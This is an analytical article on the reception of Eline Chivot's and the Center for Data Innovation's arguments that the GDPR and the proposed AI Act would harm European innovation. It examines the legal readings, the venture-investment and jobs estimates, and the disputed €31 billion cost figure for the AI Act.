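# Reception and criticism of Eline Chivot's pro-innovation case against EU AI rules

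## What Chivot argued, and the replies on law and ethics

In 2019 and 2020, Eline Chivot argued that EU rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI) would keep Europe from leading in the technology. She was then a senior policy analyst in Brussels for the Center for Data Innovation (the Center), a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. ITIF's funders include technology companies. Chivot mainly criticized the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not propose the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, until April 2021.

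Chivot came to the Center from DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association, where she managed relations with the technology industry. Before that, she worked on defence and economic policy at a think tank in The Hague, according to the European Leadership Network's undated profile, *Eline Chivot*. By 2023, when GLOBSEC listed her as a forum speaker, she was a senior adviser on digital policy to the European People's Party, the main centre-right party in the EU. A later profile from the International Center for Law & Economics, also undated and titled *Eline Chivot*, lists her as a policy analyst at the Commission.

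Wallace and Castro (2018) had already made this argument for the Center in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, published in March, two months before the GDPR applied. Chivot's report cites their paper repeatedly.

### The rules in dispute

The GDPR covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. Much of the law is older than the current wave of AI. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the GDPR extends and refines a 1995 directive.

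The dispute concerns a few articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 6 requires one of six legal grounds for any use of personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the organisation's "legitimate interests", provided the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Under Article 5, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not freely use it for another (purpose limitation) and may collect only what the purpose requires (data minimisation). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Articles 13 to 15 require whoever uses such a system to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

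### The May 2019 report

Chivot's fullest statement is *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, a report of 13 May 2019 written with Daniel Castro, the Center's director. They accept that Europe needed a common privacy law but want the GDPR reformed. Many machine learning systems become more accurate with larger data sets, and in a 2017 survey data scientists named access to data as the top barrier to AI projects. Chivot and Castro's first argument is that Article 5 makes this shortage worse, because firms can seldom know in advance which data will prove valuable and often create value by combining data sets. They give the example of BenevolentAI, a British company whose software mines clinical trials and academic papers for new drugs.

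Chivot and Castro next argue that if a rejected borrower can demand human review of an automated decision, the lender has to keep a manual process running beside the automatic one and be able to offer it at scale. More sophisticated models cost more to review, since the reviewer needs more time and expertise to check them. Explaining a decision is even harder, they argue, quoting the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls neural networks "completely opaque" even to experts. They infer that firms will fall back on less accurate systems or on human judgement.

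Castro and Chivot also point to the cost of compliance, for which they offer estimates that economists have since argued over, and to legal risk. They argue that vague provisions and steep fines push cautious firms to use less data than the law permits, while competitors in the United States and China move ahead and Europe loses ground. In a shorter version for the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, they urge haste because they expect the first movers in AI to keep their advantage, as in the early internet.

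They propose five changes to the law:

1. An independent EU advisory body, charged with promoting data innovation, could authorise data processing in the public interest across the whole Union, in areas such as health and education.
2. Firms could reuse data they already hold for new purposes if the risk to individuals is minimal and the data do not pass to another organisation.
3. The broad right to human review would go. Duties of transparency or appeal would depend on how serious a decision is, whether a person or a machine takes it.
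4. Where a duty to explain remains, basic information about how a system works and what data it uses would suffice.
5. Fines would be proportional to the harm done and to the firm's culpability.

In the longer run, they want a drastically simpler GDPR that focuses on preventing harm to consumers and gives firms more freedom in how they collect and manage data.

### How the legal premises hold up

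A year later, Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia of the European University Institute in Florence answered this line of argument in detail, in a study commissioned by the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, Sartor and Lagioia (2020) reject the claim that Europe must either give up applying the GDPR or lose the race to the United States and China. They attribute the claim to two academics, Zarsky and Hildebrandt, and their reference list contains nothing by Chivot, Castro or the Center.

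Chivot and Castro overstate their case on consent. They write of the GDPR's "requirement" to obtain consent and describe processing in the public interest as a loophole in it. In law, public interest is an alternative ground to consent, and legitimate interests is a more useful alternative for AI developers. Sartor and Lagioia think legitimate interests could cover training a model if the developer has strong security, replaces names with codes, and anonymises the data once the model is complete. They also think consent suits AI badly because it has to be specific and free, and they expect developers to rely on other grounds.

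Purpose limitation is also looser than the report suggests. Chivot and Castro quote Article 5 up to the words "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and conclude that the law generally prohibits any other use. The rest of the sentence bars further processing that is *incompatible* with the original purpose, and it deems scientific research and statistics compatible, subject to safeguards. This especially weakens the BenevolentAI example, because drug discovery is research and academic papers are mostly not personal data in any sensitive sense. Sartor and Lagioia argue that a developer can often comply with the minimisation rule by making data harder to link to individuals, without shrinking the data set.

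Sartor and Lagioia's reconciliation depends on a distinction, missing from the May report, between using a person's data to train a model and applying the model to that person. A patient's record in a training set hardly affects the patient unless someone misuses it. Using the same record in the finished model to predict the patient's health affects the patient directly, and here they would apply the rules strictly. The distinction is sensible, but they admit that regulators' existing tests of compatibility give no definite answer for typical AI cases. Chivot and Castro's second reform would write into the statute something close to what Sartor and Lagioia hope to achieve by interpretation. A firm deciding whether to start a project in 2019 could only hope that the rules would be interpreted that way.

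Chivot and Castro's strongest argument concerns Article 22, although they describe it too broadly, as a right to human review whenever a company uses AI to decide about someone. It applies only if no human has real influence on the outcome and the effect is serious, and it has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Sartor and Lagioia believe the contract exception can cover lending and recruitment, for instance where there are too many applications for people to read. Yet they also interpret the article as a prohibition that holds unless an exception applies, which is stricter than the opt-out Chivot and Castro had in mind. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let the customer obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so the exceptions make automation lawful without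 removing the second, manual process whose cost Chivot and Castro criticise. Sartor and Lagioia even wonder whether human involvement might become "redundant or dysfunctional" where machines judge better.

The duty to explain is less demanding than Chivot and Castro fear, though it is unclear how much less. A right to an explanation of an individual decision appears in a recital, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, but not in the binding text of Article 22. Chivot and Castro concede this in a footnote, but the body of their report treats explanation as something firms must be able to provide. Sartor and Lagioia find two defensible readings: individual explanations are either merely good practice or compulsory wherever technology, cost and business practice allow. Even the second reading would not compel a firm to explain a decision that cannot be explained. The two sides want similar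 things. Sartor and Lagioia would accept high-level explanations, but only if they are good enough for the person to contest the result, a condition missing from the fourth reform.

Article 83 of the GDPR already requires regulators to consider the damage people suffered and whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently when setting fines, so the fifth reform would tighten an existing test.

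The Parliament study supports Chivot almost without reservation on legal uncertainty. Sartor and Lagioia write that the GDPR "abounds in vague clauses and open standards", and that heavy penalties combined with unclear duties may keep small companies out of new ventures. They differ from Chivot on the remedy, seeing no need for major changes to the law and asking data protection authorities for guidance with worked examples.

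Neither side measured competitiveness. Sartor and Lagioia conclude that the GDPR *can* be interpreted so that it does not put EU companies at a disadvantage. This is a legal finding about what the text permits, and it is little evidence of how firms behave. Chivot and Castro rely on a survey of data scientists from before the GDPR applied, which shows that data were hard to get but cannot show that the GDPR was the reason. They also note that every organisation doing business in the EU must comply, including American ones. Any handicap therefore depends on how much of a firm's business is in Europe, and an American company can train on data from its home market in a way that a purely European one cannot. This is a narrower and more plausible claim than the one in the report's title.

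Later scholarship is more favorable to Chivot's diagnosis than the 2020 study was. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, finds that the provisions on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply to generative AI. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies a structural mismatch between the right to erasure and trained models, which hold no separate record that someone could delete. However, erasure hardly figured in Chivot's case, and CERRE's remedy is again technically grounded guidance. CERRE also wants to preserve people's right of access to their data because it helps them contest automated decisions. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find mixed European evidence on regulation and innovation,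 but more consistent evidence that uncertainty deters investment, especially by smaller firms.

### Can Europe lead on ethics without leading in AI?

Chivot's second claim, about strategy, appeared in *The EU's "softball" approach to Artificial Intelligence will lose to China's "hardball"*, a February 2019 opinion piece for Euronews. In it, Chivot and Castro (2019) attacked a Commission research report for putting values ahead of winning the AI race. They wrote that Europe will have little power to shape the ethics of AI if it does not lead in developing and adopting it. They cited private AI investment in 2016 of €2.6 to 3.5 billion in Europe against €13 to 20 billion in North America. How far behind Europe was depended on the measure, since their own figures also gave it twice as many AI start-ups as China and slightly more research papers.

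The wider exchange began after the Commission's expert group of 52 members published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, and a list of questions developers can use to check their systems. Chivot was sceptical that a "golden standard" would secure Europe's place. She told The Verge that to lead in ethical AI, "you first have to lead in AI itself" (*AI systems should be accountable, explainable, and unbiased, says EU*, 2019). Meyer's *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race* (Fortune, 2019) reports that she called competing on ethics instead of on value and accuracy "a losing strategy". She also said there was no evidence that people will trust AI only if someone can explain it. But she welcomed the Commission's plan to pilot the guidelines with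 companies first, which she contrasted with the EU's habit of regulating before asking questions.

Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, took the opposite view in the same article. He called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that could become a competitive advantage, because people would make fuller use of technology they trusted. SiliconANGLE's *EU releases guidelines for responsible AI development* (2019) carried another passage of his statement, in which he said ethics was "not a luxury feature or an add-on". He offered no evidence there for the link between ethics, trust and sales, and Chivot's challenge on that point went unanswered.

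Digital-rights groups and other critics thought industry had already softened the ethics guidelines, whereas Chivot feared that a focus on ethics would slow European industry. Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now, who sat on the expert group, told The Verge that the EU had the potential and the responsibility to be at the forefront, and that it "should not stop at ethics guidelines". In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, she and Daniel Leufer call for enforceable law and for red lines around uses that Europe should forbid. They also object that the Commission gave business a majority in the group. Meyer relays a similar criticism that Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate and another member, made to Euractiv. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives got the non-negotiable principles deleted.

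None of them was replying to Chivot. The journalists set their words beside hers, and there is no sign of a published reply to the May report that names her. The closest responses address the framing or her parent organisation, ITIF. Dignum, in *There is no AI*, calls talk of an AI race "both wrong and dangerous". *We can't regulate AI*, a web page by Jang and Kathryn Mueller that Leufer edited, responds to an ITIF list of ten harms from overly broad AI regulation, from slower development to weaker national security. Mueller, who wrote that part, objects that the list presupposes AI is mostly beneficial, and points to Clearview AI and Cambridge Analytica as small, innovative firms whose products violated people's rights. Those two cases show that innovation can be harmful, but not how much useful innovation a given rule would prevent, which was Chivot's question.

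The GDPR is a better counterexample to her claim about leadership. Europe did not lead the internet industry when it wrote that law, yet *The European Union general data protection regulation* predicts that it will influence the use of personal data worldwide. Rachel Jang, in her half of the web page, notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the GDPR a "strong foundation" for regulating AI. A large market can export binding rules without having leading companies of its own. Chivot's scepticism about voluntary guidelines was reasonable, because they lack the force of binding rules.

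Castro took the theme further that August in his own Euronews piece. According to ITIF's (2019) summary, he argued that there is no market for AI that is ethical by design, that other countries also care about AI ethics, and that Europeans have no special advantage in it. Chivot was milder in December 2019, when, according to ITIF, she told Euractiv that ethical discussions "shouldn't sidetrack us from the competitiveness discussion".

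### The White Paper response

In 2020 the Commission moved from guidelines towards legislation with a White Paper on AI, a document that sets out policy options for consultation. Chivot wrote the Center's reply that June. Chivot, in *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper*, finds the Commission contradicting itself, since it warned against overly prescriptive rules and then proposed measures that would slow the adoption of AI. She objects to unrealistic requirements on AI systems, to the neglect of data quality and to a focus on trustworthy and ethical AI that she considers too narrow. She calls the proposed conformity tests for AI systems onerous and counterproductive. The response asks the Commission to:

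- take a proportionate approach based on the "innovation principle", under which lawmakers consider the effect of a rule on innovation before they adopt it;
- ensure legal certainty and limit the cost of using AI;
- give priority to dialogue with industry;
- involve the EU's partners and democratic allies.

Chivot's broadest objection is to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. She and Castro had already rejected it for AI in the Euronews piece. Her disagreement with Access Now is plainest here, because it is about who has to prove what. Chivot argues that precaution has definite drawbacks, while the harm it is meant to prevent is uncertain. Hidvégi and Leufer had written in 2019 that AI's proponents must show that people can trust the technology, and that a benefit to society cannot by itself justify harm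 to an individual.

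## The dispute over what the GDPR cost

In their May 2019 report, Chivot and Castro gave only a few figures for the economic damage they attributed to the GDPR. Soon afterwards they collected many more in a list covering the law's first year, *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR*. It has 38 items under ten headings, and they are very different kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Items | Example |
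|---|---|---|
| Surveys of companies and professionals | 8 | Of 539 mergers specialists, 55 percent had worked on a deal that failed over worries about GDPR compliance |
| Poll by a trade association | 1 | In a poll by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, 74 percent called data protection rules the main obstacle to new technologies |
| One econometric study | 8 | Investors made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month with EU technology firms |
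| Public opinion polls | 8 | 81 percent of Europeans who give personal data online feel they have partial control over it or none |
| Counts of advertising trackers | 3 | Smaller advertising firms lost 18 to 31 percent of their reach |
| Anecdotes, official statements and other figures | 10 | 1,129 American news sites still blocked European readers in March 2019 |

Chivot and Castro do not distinguish between what companies spent on compliance, what innovation Europe lost and whether the public benefited. A company may spend millions on compliance without dropping any projects, while a start-up that never finds an investor does not show up in figures on compliance spending. Even high spending and lost innovation would not prove the law a mistake if people valued the protection enough.

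### The venture capital study

Eight of the items come from a single study of venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU with deals in the United States before and after May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

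effect of the GDPR = (change in the EU) − (change in the United States)

Subtracting the American change removes anything that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in investment. The remaining difference is the effect of the GDPR only if both places would have followed parallel trends without it. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference in trend before the law applied, which makes that assumption plausible.

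The first version of the study, from November 2018, used deals from July 2017 to September 2018, so only four months of data came after the GDPR took effect. It estimated that, relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount invested per deal fell by 39.6 percent. Both figures are less certain than they look. A simpler regression gave a 9 percent fall in deals, and the 39.6 percent is a logarithmic coefficient, equivalent to a fall of about 33 percent.

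Chivot and Castro used a later version with data up to April 2019, which has the usually quoted figures of 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals and 33.8 percent less raised per deal. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the final paper's publisher, INFORMS, a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

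The best reason to blame the GDPR for the gap is that deals fell more for firms that depend heavily on data (30.7 percent) than for other firms (15.5 percent). According to the abstract of the published paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the effects were also considerably smaller between the law's enactment in 2016 and its application in 2018. Some results in the 2018 version of the paper fit this explanation less well. Firms more than nine years old lost a larger share of their deals (29.5 percent) than firms under three (19 percent), and firms in between showed no significant drop in the number of deals.

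Chivot and Castro describe these results as if European investment had shrunk, writing that the number of deals "decreased by 26.1 percent", but the figure is a shortfall relative to the United States. In their February 2026 research review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021. The GDPR may have slowed that growth, which would still be a loss.

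Chivot's parent organisation, ITIF, went further than she did. Its *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) put the fall at more than 50 percent. Combining the early estimates for the number and size of deals gives about 50 percent, but Jia and colleagues' own estimate of the fall in total money raised was 26.5 percent.

Jia and colleagues caution that their estimate is too high if investors moved money from Europe to America, because the comparison would count that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. They could not tell whether investors had given up on European firms or were waiting to see how regulators would behave. They also warn that less investment is not necessarily a loss to society, since some of the missing firms might have done harm. Because the study covers venture deals, it cannot show what happened to research inside established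 companies.

A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), suggests that some of the missing money was American. It found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or finance them alone. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports about 21 percent fewer EU deals led by American investors, and 13 percent less money. The data again end in 2019, so they cannot show whether those investors came back.

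### How 3,604 jobs became 39,000

Chivot and Castro published two different figures for jobs within a few weeks. In the May report, they wrote that lower venture investment was "costing Europe up to 39,000 jobs". In the list, they wrote that it could reduce employment by up to about 30,000 jobs a year. Each figure matches the top of a range in the November 2018 version of the venture study.

The calculation covers only firms up to three years old. Jia and colleagues estimated how much investment these firms had lost, scaled the loss up to a full year, and divided it by the amount such firms raise per employee per year. They did not know how many people each firm employed, only a band such as 10 to 50. Investment per employee could therefore be anywhere from $123,000 to $1.02 million, and the number of jobs varies just as widely. They also estimated the lost investment in two ways, which gave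 two ranges:

- 3,604 to 29,819 jobs, from the total money raised;
- 4,705 to 38,931 jobs, from the number of deals and their average size.

Jia and colleagues gave the lower range in their introduction and called the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Chivot and Castro cited a Forbes article with "40,000 Tech Jobs" in its headline for the 39,000 figure, rather than the study itself. Their "up to" is accurate, but "costing" implies that the jobs were already lost, when the figure was a rough estimate of jobs at risk. Neither publication mentions that the low end of each range is about an eighth of the high end.

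The true number could lie outside both ranges. Jia and colleagues left out the compliance jobs that the GDPR created, and counting them would lower the net loss. They also left out jobs at businesses that serve start-ups and any losses after the first four months, and counting those would raise it.

### What the surveys found

The most striking compliance figure in the list is Chivot and Castro's claim, drawn from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, that over 40 percent of companies had spent $10.1 million on compliance. PwC published the survey in December 2017, five months before the GDPR applied, and its title refers to budgets. In *How to Create Your GDPR Budget*, Poremba (2018) describes the money as spent, but only by organisations that had already finished preparing. The 40 percent is a share of those organisations and does not represent companies in general. In *The Cost of GDPR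 Compliance*, Poremba reports a PwC survey of 300 executives in which only 12 percent expected to spend more than $10 million.

Other surveys produced much lower numbers. MediaPost reports that in a survey for TrustArc, a privacy compliance company, 7 percent of EU firms had set aside at least $1 million for compliance, compared with 25 percent of American firms. On compliance budgets, at least, this counts against the claim that the GDPR handicaps Europe relative to America, although the American firms in the sample may have been larger.

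Chivot and Castro also take six items from a survey of 550 privacy professionals by the IAPP and the accounting firm EY. They correctly report average spending of $1.3 million, with another $1.8 million expected. They are less accurate about data protection officers, the staff who oversee compliance. IAPP (2018) asked for the main reason a company had such an officer, and 52 percent chose the legal requirement while 48 percent chose a valuable purpose in the company. Chivot and Castro write that the 52 percent think the role serves no valuable business function, but the respondents did not say that. Nearly all the companies planned to keep the officer after the GDPR work was complete.

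Chivot and Castro also draw on the same survey for their claim that 19 percent of organisations under the GDPR think full compliance is impossible. Only organisations that were not yet fully compliant answered that question, and 19 percent of them expected "never" to comply fully. The IAPP's own summary is equally imprecise about this figure, but Chivot and Castro omit its positive finding that every compliance task had become less difficult than a year earlier.

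Using the Commission's Eurobarometer survey of June 2019, they report that 63 percent of Europeans had never heard of the GDPR or did not know exactly what it was. Only about half of this group had never heard of it, so roughly two-thirds of Europeans had heard of a technical law a year after it took effect. Whether that is a failure depends on what one expected. Awareness is also weak evidence of whether the law protects people, since a person can benefit from a security rule without knowing its name.

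Chivot and Castro have a stronger case when they say the GDPR had not visibly raised trust. They cite a Commission poll in which trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade six months after the law took effect. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent, broke the same year. The poll cannot separate the law's effect on trust from the scandal's.

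### The replies

Privacy advocates mostly answered that it was too soon to judge. In May 2019, in The Hill's *One year later, EU privacy law faces tough questions*, Lindsay Barrett of Georgetown Law said a year was too early to call the law an obvious success or failure. Johnny Ryan of Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, had told the US Senate that regulators were only starting to enforce the GDPR and that its full effect would take years. France had fined Google about $57 million that January, and the Irish regulator was running more than a dozen investigations into American technology firms.

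In the article, Castro argued that the GDPR had done little for consumers and had entrenched the largest advertising networks. Ryan replied that growth at Google and Facebook in Europe had slowed since the law began. Both claims could be true, because a company can grow more slowly and still gain on its smaller rivals. Neither Castro nor Ryan was responding to Chivot.

The point about enforcement is a good answer to the charge that the GDPR brought no benefits, since firms that expect no penalty have little reason to change. It is a weaker answer on costs, because companies pay lawyers and redesign products before any fines are issued, and investors can back away even earlier. Stricter enforcement could also bring new costs. Martin and von Grafenstein find that online tracking fell sharply after May 2018 and then largely recovered within 6 to 18 months, probably in part because regulators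 tolerated doubtful consent practices. Because of this recovery, the list's early figures on advertising firms are also a poor guide to the lasting effect.

In its June 2020 review, the Commission concluded that the GDPR had broadly met its aims, but acknowledged uneven enforcement and difficulties for small companies. In a comment on ITIF's website, Chivot said the review cast "an unflattering light" on many of the law's shortcomings, yet the Commission seemed "determined to double down by layering on even more rules", meaning the planned AI law and a wider right for people to move their data between services. In its second review, in July 2024, the Commission again defended the GDPR and called for stronger enforcement, more support for small companies and more consistent interpretation. The Commission and Chivot agreed on several of the problems but disagreed about whether the rules themselves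 caused them.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford disputes the general claim that regulation explains why Europe trails the United States in technology, without singling out Chivot. She blames a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's weaker record in attracting foreign talent. The timing supports her argument, because Europe was already far behind before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

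Bradford's argument does not refute the venture study, however. Long-standing weaknesses cannot easily explain why European deals fell behind their earlier trend in mid-2018, and Jia and colleagues' method is designed to filter such weaknesses out. Bradford's causes could account for most of the gap even if the GDPR widened it somewhat, which would undercut Chivot's emphasis on fixing the GDPR. *Why GDPR reform isn't enough*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, similarly argues that changes to the GDPR alone will not start a wave of innovation while service companies face high costs in expanding across EU borders.

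### The evidence by 2026

Martin and von Grafenstein's review is the best guide to the later research. They expected to find modest effects at most and changed their working title when the evidence contradicted this expectation. They conclude that the GDPR has, on balance, a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe. This supports the direction of Chivot's argument, though few of the studies they accept report a large figure.

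Much of their case rests on German surveys. In Bitkom's polls since 2020, between 56 and 100 percent of companies said that the GDPR had made innovation projects fail or kept them from starting in the past year, up from 14 percent when Bitkom first asked in 2019. In a 2019 survey by ZEW, an economic research institute, 35 percent of firms said the law complicated innovation, under 5 percent said it helped, and 40 percent said it had no effect. Both sets of results suggest that the GDPR hindered innovation, but they cannot show how valuable the abandoned projects were. Companies that want the law relaxed also have a reason to complain about it, and Bitkom represents such companies.

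Econometric work on the ZEW data found a smaller effect. Total innovation did not fall up to 2020, but firms shifted from products new to the market, whose sales fell by 0.9 percent, towards products new only to the firm, whose sales rose by 1.8 percent. A study of patents found that EU companies' AI patents fell by 1.1 percent in total after 2018. Small losses can still add up over many years, but Martin and von Grafenstein know of no estimates for the years after about 2021.

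They reject several studies that critics of the GDPR cite. One found that a third of the apps in Google's Play store disappeared around 2018 and that half as many new apps were arriving. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* uses this study as evidence of harm. But Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, and Apple's store had no similar loss.

The claim that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20 percent is also doubtful. Mario Draghi, who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, has used it. It comes from a study of cloud computing by Mert Demirer and colleagues, who found that by 2020, relative to earlier trends, European customers of a global provider stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing power than American customers. They inferred the 20 percent from the shift between storage and computing, assuming that the GDPR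 makes storage more expensive relative to computing. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the law covers both. They also find it implausible that manufacturers, which handle relatively little personal data, cut back most, and they think the American AI boom explains much of the gap.

That boom might also have widened the gap in venture capital. The similar result for the rest of the world weakens this objection, and Martin and von Grafenstein do not raise it against the venture study. They treat the study's numbers as worrying "if confirmed", which seems right because the result rests on one year of data after the law.

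Some companies did gain from the GDPR. Among 11 large American financial firms, those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI, perhaps because the law had forced them to organize their data. The GDPR also created a market for compliance software, which American firms now dominate. Neither gain does much for the European companies the policy was meant to help.

The evidence is clearer on the GDPR's compliance burden than on its effect on innovation. Six years after the GDPR took effect, nearly 80 percent of German companies had not fully implemented it, and about as many said it made their business processes more complicated. One Nordic medical consortium reported spending more time on compliance than on research. But in Finland, a national law held back research with medical registries, while the GDPR had no measurable effect on that research.

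The benefits remain the least studied of the three. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical paper on whether the GDPR increased trust, and it found no increase. They did find that tracking fell slightly and that people who refuse consent can avoid it more easily. *Exploring the economic impact of GDPR for tomorrow's Europe*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, summarises a paper that similarly found that people's new rights improved transparency but only partly made them better off. None of this research measures the value of privacy to people who regard it as a right, and the economists studying investment were not trying to measure it.

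Researchers who accept that the law does harm still disagree on how to fix it. Martin wants legislators to loosen the rules on collecting and reusing data, which is close to what Chivot and Castro proposed in 2019. Von Grafenstein, his co-author, thinks the text is already flexible and blames legal uncertainty and cautious national authorities, especially in Germany. The paper that Clifford Chance summarises also favours gradual improvements over wholesale reform, and Judith Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), blames implementation more than regulation itself.

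## How the case against regulation fared as the AI Act advanced

In June 2020 Chivot asked the Commission to limit the cost of using AI. In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller, also a senior policy analyst at the Center, tried to estimate that cost under the proposed AI Act in a report titled *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* He predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk AI system would face compliance costs of up to €400,000.

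Most of the cost comes from the rules for high-risk systems, which in the Commission's proposal included AI used in education, hiring, credit, policing and border control. According to the report's introduction on ITIF's website, companies would have to train such a system on complete and representative data, document it, keep it under human oversight, check that it complies with the law, register it in an EU database and monitor it after sale. They would also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products.

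### How 17 percent became €31 billion

The figure behind the estimate came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had studied compliance costs for the Commission together with two consultancies. CEPS replied to the Center that September. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) accepts that 17 percent is its own number but objects to how Mueller used it. He had written that the law would add 17 percent of overhead to "all AI spending". CEPS had meant the 17 percent for high-risk systems only, which it assumed to be 10 percent of all AI systems, and only for companies that did none of the required work already. The calculation CEPS had in mind looks roughly like this:

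cost = AI investment × high-risk share × 17 percent × share of the required work that is new to the firm

CEPS infers that Mueller multiplied 17 percent by a high forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025, which amounts to setting both shares at 100 percent. Dividing €31 billion by 0.17 gives total investment of about €182 billion. The table illustrates the same formula with other shares and does not reproduce CEPS's own totals. Its last column assumes, only as an example, that firms already do half of what the law requires.

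| High-risk share of AI investment | Cost over five years | Cost if half the work is not new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (the Center's headline) | €31 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 35 percent (Mueller's share for high-risk sectors) | €10.9 billion | €5.4 billion |
| 10 percent (CEPS's assumption) | €3.1 billion | €1.6 billion |

The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk, which would give €1.6 to €4.7 billion before any deduction. All these sums use a share of systems in place of a share of spending. If high-risk systems cost more to build than the average system, as they may well do, the true figure would be higher.

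The 35 percent figure comes from Mueller's report, which counted about that share of sectors, by value, as high-risk but did not apply it to the headline figure. When the Commission called his findings flawed for the same reason as CEPS, he told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed and that the Commission had picked its 10 percent arbitrarily. CEPS and the Commission both answered that the law classes particular uses within a sector as high-risk. In education, for example, a system that assesses students or decides who gets a place is high-risk, but one that draws up the timetable is not.

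Even if Mueller was right about the 35 percent, his formula yields about €11 billion, nearly two-thirds less than the estimate he was defending. He was more convincing when he said that nobody knew the true share. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes him as saying that the whole debate depends on it, and he pointed out that regulators could lengthen the list later. CEPS concedes that researchers could reasonably challenge its 10 percent. In December 2021 the Center changed its argument. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) objected in *More Than Meets The AI* that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. This is a better objection, because a loose definition raises costs whatever the correct percentage is, though only for software with a high-risk use.

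CEPS did not examine the predicted fall in investment. Tech Monitor puts it at €10.9 billion, which is a fifth of about €55 billion, not €182 billion. Either the two headline figures were calculated from different totals, or the site confused lost investment with the yearly compliance cost, which Mueller expected to exceed €10 billion by 2025.

### The €400,000 small firm

The €400,000 figure comes from adding two estimates in the CEPS study. Setting up a quality management system and checking one product would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year. The maximum setup cost plus one year's upkeep is €401,450. Mueller's "up to" is therefore accurate for the first year of a company that has no quality management system and pays the maximum. In the second year that company would pay €71,400, and a second product would cost less because the system would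 already exist.

The word "typical" is harder to defend. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the high figure came from an expert on medical devices who was thinking of companies with 100 employees, whereas Mueller applied it to firms with up to 50. The official called it a "truly exceptional case" because most such companies already have quality systems under product safety law. The press release also refers to firms that *deploy* high-risk AI, but CEPS notes that only providers, the companies that put a system on the market, need a quality management system.

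Mueller replied that if established companies already have these systems, the law favours them over newcomers. A start-up selling recruitment software, for example, has no medical-device paperwork to reuse. The argument is his best in the exchange, and the Commission partly conceded it by pointing to its support programmes for new entrants.

### What counts as a cost of the law

The rest of the dispute was about business-as-usual costs, meaning what a company would spend on a practice even if no law required it. The Commission argued that firms have to make their AI accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell it. Mueller answered that this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission's spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

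Mueller's retort addresses whether Europe needed the law, but it does not correct the estimate. If most firms already test for accuracy, the law costs them little and changes little about what they do, so its costs and benefits both fall on the firms that do not test. The retort does weaken any claim that the law would bring low costs and large benefits at the same companies. Mueller also rejected the benefits the Commission expected from public trust, saying there was no evidence that a "trust gap" held back European start-ups. Chivot had raised a similar doubt in 2019.

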